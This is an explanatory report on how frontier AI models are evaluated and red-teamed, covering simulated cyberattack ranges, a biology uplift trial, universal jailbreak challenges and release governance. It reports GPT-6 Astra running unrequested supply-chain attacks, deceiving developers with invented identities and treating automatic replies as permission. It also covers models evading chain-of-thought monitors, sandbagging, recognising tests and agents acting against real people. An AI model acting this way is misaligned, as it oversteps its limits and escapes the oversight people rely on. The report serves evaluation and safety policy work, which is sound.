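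UK AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the attack as a sequence of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Unlike shorter tests, which check one skill at a time, this test requires the model to combine those skills across several machines and keep track of what it has learned.

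In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

The test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which nobody defended, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. NIST adds that the network contains an intentional attack path, so there was certain to be a way through. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the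 ordinary office systems, so the test barely measured its skill with the equipment itself.

A month later, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first result is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least this large between two sets of ten attempts would appear about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally capable. The improvement is probably real, though, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Small changes in these scores still don't mean much. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, while AISI's post in May reports 3.

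Other models soon finished The Last Ones too. By the time CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, four closed models had finished it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average.

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company with three separate groups of systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not plant a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had succeeded in every run they completed.

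| Test | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An error in the setup made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and no security team was watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Even so, both Astra models developed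 techniques to get through that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The jump from no successes to a perfect score is a problem for anyone who sets thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have had almost no warning. Counting completed steps, as AISI does for The Last Ones, gives an earlier signal.

Results also depend on how long evaluators let a model work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. A 15-hour limit would have turned about half of its successes into failures. The fastest run cost about $50. At the same average price per token, that is roughly 22 million tokens, nearly nine times the limit in AISI's suite of short tasks.

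### Novices in a biology laboratory

Simulated networks are useful because software behaves much the same in a test as it does elsewhere. In biology, exam questions are a weaker test of practical help, because a model can answer virology questions better than experts do and still not help a beginner keep cell cultures alive.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to grow cells,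 assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these three tasks model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It met that threshold among participants who attended nearly every session.

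Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the work. For 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group completed the step. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was wide, from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still suggests that the AI models' effect was well below the fivefold increase in the previous section's invented example, although that example concerned a complete attack and the trial measured laboratory tasks.

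The main result leaves open the possibility that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard that blocked a release only after a statistically significant result would therefore have had a nearly two-in-three chance of letting through a model that doubled the odds. Judging the model by the upper end of the estimated range would be safer, and it would reward developers for running larger trials, which narrow the range.

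Some features of the trial probably made the models look weaker than they were. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed the models an image of their work, and nobody could use the models outside the sessions. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. In other respects, the trial was easier than real life, because the laboratory was ready, the materials were in stock, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

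Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The most lasting lesson may be that written tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners. This complicates release decisions because a company can run a written test in a day, while this trial took eight weeks in the laboratory. Its results came out six months later, when newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

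### Harmful actions that nobody requested

The hacking and biology tests measure what a model can do when someone wants it to succeed. Evaluators also need to know what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They call this its propensity, and they can't measure it by telling the model to try its best.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks before its release and published the results on 28 September 2026. In these attacks, an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. The evaluators gave the model a security task in a simulated environment that also contained software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried one through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.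 In some runs the model invented identities to deceive developers, and in some it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. No real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity.

How much of this was disobedience is debatable. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. These attacks were rarer but more worrying, because the new instructions were hard to mistake for permission.

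OpenAI, by contrast, found in its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI was describing results across its tests, while AISI had built a scenario using information from earlier incidents. For a release decision, a bad result in one realistic scenario should probably count for more than a good average, since one successful attack on widely used software could affect many people.

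Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to stress that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI made a similar point about its own method, which uses past incidents to decide what to look for. Evaluators also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI called how to do this an urgent and open question.

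### Evaluation awareness

AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of the Astra test. If the model noticed that the environment was artificial, it may have been more careful than in a real one because it suspected a test, or less careful because it believed that nothing was at stake.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, described by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, found that in some scenarios the company's models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, because it measures this awareness imperfectly. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because someone had instructed it to, or because a low score would make its release more likely or its monitoring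 lighter.

Tests can greatly understate a model's failure rate if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary situations, recognises a share *a* of its tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Evaluators will measure a failure rate of *p* × (1 − *a*). If the model recognises 80% of its tests, a true failure rate of 5% will look like 1%. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew *a*, but they can count only the cases of recognition they detect. They would therefore tend to underestimate *a*, and their corrected failure rate would still tend to be too low.

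They detect many of these cases by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. This shows that the models can hide their reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so on their own.

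A test environment can also contain clues that its builders overlooked. In an experiment that AISI reported in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator, and part of the institute's research history. AISI had already taken some precautions against this.

Evaluation awareness may be less of a problem for capability tests than for tests of good behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested can pass a behaviour test by behaving well, but to hide an ability it has to hold back on purpose. Nobody can be sure how long this difference will last. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that current capability evaluations are not strong evidence that a model has no hidden abilities or tendencies. It says the same of auditing games, in which researchers try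 to uncover a problem that others have hidden in a model. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Even an honest model can exceed what a test can measure. AISI summarises models' results on its short hacking tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's separate tests of software tasks imply a similar rate.

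By May the method was close to failing. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the tight token limit, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but couldn't measure it. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Human experts had also completed only a few of the longest tasks under timed conditions, so the estimates are least certain for these tasks, which matter most.

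If a standard sets a threshold of, say, 40 hours, a suite of 12-hour tasks can't show that a model is below it, because a model with a perfect score could have a horizon above or below 40 hours. A developer could truthfully report that no test showed the model crossing the threshold, but that would be no evidence that the model was below it.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Anthropic warned in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing tests were poor indicators of what a model could do or how safe it was. On 13 November 2026 it published detailed recommendations, mostly about how to test a model's responses to users. The company wrote that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

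Anthropic gives the example of a test that counts refusals, on which a model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but would fail people in a crisis. In capability tests, a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so the results can understate what the model can do. Seemingly minor choices also affect results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and in what order the answers appear.

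Many tests consist of a single question and answer, but people who want harmful information often approach it gradually. In an Anthropic example described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an effort to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

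Grading is another weak point. Companies increasingly use AI models as judges because there are too many conversations for people to read. According to Anthropic, these judges may favour longer answers and models from their own developer, and may accept a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. The company recommends checking the judges against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty. In a related test from August, a model judging proposals for AI safety research agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

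Anthropic has an interest in how others test its models, but most of these recommendations would make the tests harder to pass. They would also help outside reviewers, who could repeat a test if the developer documented the test's settings.

### Short testing windows and changed models

Outside evaluators often get a model shortly before its release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says it turned to automated tests early, partly because it has little time to learn as much as it can. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI completed 12 runs of Zero Energy in those four days, but would not have had time to build a new test in response to the results.

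More time for testing before release would help, up to a point. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, quotes a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive that developers share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, similar to the 20 business days in the EU Code. Both periods are about half as long as the laboratory work in the biology trial, so regulators who want evidence from such trials will have to accept results from earlier models or ask developers to start much sooner.

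Evaluators may also test something different from what customers receive. When AISI announced its Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is relevant to what an ordinary user could do, but it doesn't affect the finding about the model's capabilities, which matters if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, recommends testing both the underlying model and the complete system with its safeguards.

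The released model can also be more dangerous than the tested one. Mythos Preview improved between April and May without a change of name. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring developers to repeat the automated tests on the exact version they plan to release. A typical run costs $168 and takes less than a day, so cost is a weak reason not to repeat them.

### How evaluators can get stronger evidence

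More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and their results are more relevant to real use. AISI plans to make the next version of Zero Energy more realistic by isolating its systems better from one another and starting some runs from outside the network. But realism can make a test less safe. Internet access, for example, brings a test closer to real use but also lets a model do real damage. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its own evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access after incidents of its own, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, both giving up some realism to keep their tests contained.

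Another option is to keep the tests secret and change them often. A reader of Marcus's article compared the risk of known tests to the case of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The reader argued that developers who know the protocol in advance will train their models to recognise it. Unannounced tests would make this harder, but a developer that fails a secret test can't easily challenge the result, and the public can't check that the test was fair. Evaluators could publish the method and the standard for passing while keeping the specific tasks secret until they retire them. A model could still detect that a situation looks artificial.

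Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations as it works. In principle, they could look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be especially useful if the model's written reasoning became unreliable. However, researchers need confirmed examples of the pattern to look for, and finding no pattern could mean either that the model did not recognise the test or that they looked in the wrong place. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game where the organisers know which models are holding back, but evaluators of a new model do not have that information.

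A safety margin, which the EU Code already requires, depends on the fewest assumptions because it applies whatever the reason for an underestimate, but its size is hard to choose. AISI had some of the best data in the world on AI hacking when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The prediction failed on the first attempt, so a margin based on expert forecasts would have been too small. Where a test can measure partial progress, a developer could set the margin in completed steps. Where models have already reached the top of the test, the developer would have to assume that they have the ability.

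## What does red teaming add, and what can it prove?

Evaluators usually measure dangerous abilities with the filters switched off, so their results show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Red teamers leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. If an evaluation finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a weapon, the safety of releasing it depends on how hard it would be for a determined customer to get that guidance.

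A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A single forbidden answer rarely helps much with a complicated crime, so red teamers who work on severe risks look for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information.

### How an exercise runs

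Anthropic published an unusually full account of its red teaming when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model is now old, but the account shows each step of an exercise and some of the choices that affect the result.

Organisers first choose whom to imitate and what harm to prevent. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people with a basic technical background who want to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. After consulting specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the company concluded that such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore focused on universal jailbreaks. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that are already easy to find.

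The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block certain content. Red teamers had to get past these classifiers and get a useful answer.

Organisers then decide how much access and help the attackers get. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants received feedback on how complete each answer was, which a real attacker wouldn't have. This made it a harder test of the safeguards. The feedback probably mattered, because nobody solved the sixth question without at least 40 rounds of it. But the challenge had a closing date, and real attackers can keep trying indefinitely.

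Red teaming needs people who can defeat safeguards and people who can tell whether a technical answer is correct, and few people can do both. Anthropic dealt with this by giving the attackers a fixed list of questions and grading the answers against a scoring guide. It invited 405 people to its first trial. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that nearly 185 actively took part, for a $15,000 reward. They spent about 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

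In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives more detail on the winners. One team used a truly universal jailbreak and another came close, while the other two used several different jailbreaks. (HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, counts 339 participants in total. If Anthropic's description is the right one, more people tried and the success rate was lower.)

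### Grading, fixing and retesting

A jailbreak can work and still be of little use if the answers are poor. Anthropic's scoring guide gave points for technical details that usually appeared when the model answered without safeguards. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed earned about 69% as many points as answers given without safeguards, though on one question they scored slightly higher. Anthropic concluded that many jailbreaks make a model less capable. But the company acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they had passed, so they had no reason to look for the missing details.

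In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking, with levels from 0 to 4. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. They add up the scores to get a level, which they can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, regardless of the other factors.

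Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This seems right for an old flaw, but "existing tools" include other companies' public models. A jailbreak's score could therefore fall because several companies had released equally dangerous models, even if nobody had become safer.

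The developer then tries to block the attack and tests the system again. In one experiment, Anthropic had a language model write variations on attacks from the first half of its records, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

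The repair also raised the share of legitimate questions that the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. A developer could pass any red-team test by blocking everything, so a red-team result means little without the rate of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrongly blocked cybersecurity requests for Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, than for earlier models, to be more confident of catching the harmful ones.

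### Who does the attacking

Developers can use their own staff, outside experts, the public or automated tools. Each group tends to find different problems.

| Kind of red teaming | Coverage | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Deep, with full knowledge of the safeguards, but limited to the team's own ideas | Salaries; easy to repeat for each version | None |
| Outside experts | Deep on a few topics | Many hours from scarce specialists | High for a government body, lower for paid contractors |
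| Public bounty | Many people and ideas, with uneven effort | Prizes for successes, plus staff to check the claims | The attackers are outsiders, but the developer sets the rules |
| Automated attacks | Thousands of attempts, often variations on known attacks | Low per attempt once someone has built the tool | Depends on who runs them |

Bounties can buy a lot of testing for little money. Anthropic paid $55,000 for its public challenge, in which participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, or less than 20 cents a chat before staff costs. A company can also run a bounty before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system that was not yet public. After release, the top reward was $26,000. A skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn it would make $520 an hour.

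These rewards have to compete with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere. Anthropic hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, and said it might raise the rewards if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than it paid. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty that continued after release also tested whether the company's monitoring could spot people who had got past the classifiers.

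Automated tests are best at checking that old attacks no longer work. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic applied known attacks to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 prompts, and its safeguards blocked 99.7% of them. The large number of prompts is a little misleading, since they all came from the same 25 questions and already known attacks. Automated tools can also find new attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced a tool that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

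### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI has probably published the most useful outside evidence, because it has attacked many companies' models over several years. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports the institute's results from May 2024. The institute tried basic attacks on four models, five times in a row, and the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases.

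By December 2025, some safeguards were much better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The second jailbreak still worked on 89% of requests, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

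The fortyfold increase comes from only two tests, and progress elsewhere was uneven. The time testers needed differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies, and an open-weight model took 20 minutes. Within a single model, testers needed five hours to get it to comply with biological requests but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to use a good result in biology to support a claim about hacking.

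More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The institute continued to break the safeguards of new systems in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Defences outside biology may have improved since the 10-minute result, although the models and requests were different.

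UK AISI also disagrees somewhat with Anthropic about the quality of the information attackers get. It reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. The two findings may be compatible, because UK AISI was looking for strong jailbreaks, while Anthropic's participants only had to reach a passing score. For a release decision, UK AISI's result seems the better guide to what a serious attacker could achieve.

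### How a result becomes a release condition

Anthropic's May 2025 policy made red teaming an explicit condition for releasing models that needed what it called ASL-3 safeguards. The company had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. If it wasn't, the company had to restrict the model's release and the training of more capable models.

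A footnote said the condition did not specify how many hours the exercise should last, what access the attackers should have or what counted as a pass. The pass mark would depend partly on how well the company could detect and repair jailbreaks. The footnote also warned that a model might never pass if the developer published its weights or let untrusted users retrain it without supervision, because both make the safeguards easy to remove.

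Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the evidence for Opus 4's safeguards: attacks on the company's classifiers during development, tests shortly before release, and the bounty. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

Some of this evidence was indirect. The public challenge tested an earlier set of classifiers on chemical weapons, while the classifiers in the product at first covered only biological weapons. The newer classifiers were also smaller and designed to wrongly block fewer requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to defeat. It compared the two systems on a set of strong attacks from earlier testing. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of them, and the newer one blocked 98.3%.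 This result is reassuring about known attacks, but it doesn't show how well the newer system would block untried ones.

Before release, testers also found a few jailbreaks that might have been effective, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. The company concluded that it had met the standard, which it interpreted as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely attacks. It saw no sound basis for a numerical target. Its interpretation was reasonable given the vague wording, but the company chose it in the same document where it declared that it had passed.

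Anthropic dropped the ASL-3 standard when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic still promises continual red teaming, but the test is now the looser "strong argument" described earlier. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's new safety goals include red-teaming methods that outperform hundreds of bounty participants. The company will publicly grade its own progress towards these goals. Such a goal may well lead to better testing, but missing it doesn't stop a release.

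### What a clean result rules out

Suppose red teamers make *n* attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible value of *p* is the one that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

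The table shows what this limit would mean if people made a million attempts after release.

| Clean attempts before release | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a test can easily miss a success rate that would matter after release. If 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, then 3,000 attempts will all fail about 74% of the time, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.74. At that rate, about 100 of a million attempts after release would succeed. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

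The same formula applies to people. In Anthropic's first trial, none of about 185 active participants found a universal jailbreak. That result was compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% among similar people making a similar effort. In the public challenge, 4 of 339 people (1.2%) got answers to every question. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and questions were different, but it isn't surprising that a larger group succeeded after a smaller one had failed.

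### Why attackers break the formula

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but red teamers often try many versions of the same idea. If 3,000 failed attempts use ten approaches, and each approach either always works or never does, the testers have only ten independent results. As with ten failed capability tests, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent attempts.

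After release, attackers learn from their failures and from one another. A failed attempt may still show which part of the request the classifier blocked, so the next one has a better chance. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people don't have to search for one. The expert who broke UK AISI's first model in 10 minutes used a weakness that was already public.

Suppose again that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, but that the first success reveals a jailbreak that works half the time, and everyone starts using it. On average, the first success comes after 10,000 attempts. If nobody repairs the safeguards, the remaining 990,000 of the million attempts produce about 495,000 successes, compared with 100 in the simple calculation. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after another 10,000 attempts, it produces only about 5,000 successes.

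The speed of repair can therefore matter more than the original success rate. Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 depended on fast repair. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It argued that an attacker who needs help for weeks would find this very hard to work with. The argument is weaker against an attacker who saves up questions for the days when a jailbreak works, or one who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a secret jailbreak long before the bounty hunters did.

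When someone eventually breaks every system, the effort required is often a better measure than the success rate. If a universal jailbreak takes an expert 50 hours, a casual user is unlikely to find one. But at Anthropic's top reward, those hours would cost $26,000, far less than the €1 million that the EU's Code of Practice assumes some thieves would spend on stealing a model's weights. An organised group might be able to afford that. Automated attacks could also make expert hours a poor guide, because a tool that takes months to build can then attack many models with little extra effort.

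### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a red-team test shows only that the testers, with the time and access they had, did not defeat that version of the safeguards on the questions they tried. The result is stronger evidence if the testers were skilled, had more help than real attackers would have, and were paid more if they succeeded. It provides little evidence about other topics or later versions of the system. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and refused more readily than it otherwise would.

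How people use a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of AI agents play a simple survival game and changed only the rule for who lost out when the group failed. In each of seven sets of models, the average share of eliminated agents changed by 22 to 58 percentage points. Such a simplified game can't predict what would happen in a company, but it suggests that a developer should repeat its tests when customers start combining models in new ways.

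One confirmed universal jailbreak disproves the claim that nobody can find one, but no number of failed attempts can prove that claim. Finding a jailbreak does not show that a catastrophe would follow, however. The model's answers might be wrong, or no better than what a search engine provides, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

Anyone who reports a failure should make it possible for others to check. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* recommends recording the exact version and settings, repeating the attack to see how often it works, having independent experts grade the answers, and comparing those answers with public sources. These precautions are sensible, but a developer shouldn't wait for a perfect study before restricting a system that seems dangerous. Reviewers can require less proof for a temporary restriction than for a permanent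 one.

Whether to release a model after it fails a test depends partly on whether the developer can fix the problem. If the fix holds up on retesting, release may still be reasonable. If the attack exploits something that would take months to repair, or if testers keep finding new jailbreaks of the same kind, the developer has good reason to wait. Some problems will appear only after release, as did the weakness people reported in Claude Fable 5.

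### Is red teaming theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed early exercises and found that they differed widely in purpose, in what they tested and in what happened afterwards. It accepted that red teaming could be useful, but argued that offering it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater". If nobody sets the scope or the pass mark beforehand, a company can report that it held an exercise without saying what result would have stopped the release.

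This was a fair description of the GPT-4 exercise, in which no result would automatically have blocked the launch. Practice has improved since then. Anthropic's challenges had fixed questions, passing scores and a definition of success, and the company published the successes as well as the failures. Red teaming with outsiders has also been more than a performance. AISI reports that its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes.

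Standards work has moved in the same direction. AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and published an example safety case for safeguards in May. In July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that companies use internally, and in October it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. Anthropic's severity scale would give companies and governments a common way to describe a failure, if others adopt it.

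The criticism still holds for release decisions, because developers have defined how to run red teaming much more fully than what counts as passing. Anthropic's 2025 standard had no numerical pass mark, and its replacement is less specific about what red teaming must show. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each danger threshold with a measurable threshold for the safeguards. A model that reached the danger threshold couldn't go ahead until its safeguards met theirs, and the developer would have to explain beforehand why such safeguards would keep the risk tolerable.

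For a model that can help beginners make known weapons, such a rule might require three outside teams to spend 100 expert hours each without finding a universal jailbreak. The developer would also have to show that it can block a newly reported jailbreak within two days. These numbers are invented, and three failed attempts would be weak evidence of how often such teams succeed, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per team. The rule would mainly set a minimum for the effort an attack requires. Most systems would probably fail it today, because the longest time to find a universal jailbreak in UK AISI's 2025 report is a little over seven hours. A developer that wanted to release a system that failed would have to argue openly for a lower threshold.

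## Who reviews the evidence, and who can refuse a release?

Applying a pass mark involves four jobs, which different people can do: running the tests, checking the developer's reasoning, deciding whether the model may be released, and enforcing that decision. A scheme that lets outsiders run tests can easily be confused with one that lets them decide on release, but the developer has to obey them only in the second.

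### Who does each job now

Developers run most of the tests themselves. They also give early access to outside evaluators such as METR, and to the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five leading US developers and had completed more than 40 assessments, on a budget of about $15 million. All of this is voluntary, and UK AISI has no regulatory powers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's June 2026 order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

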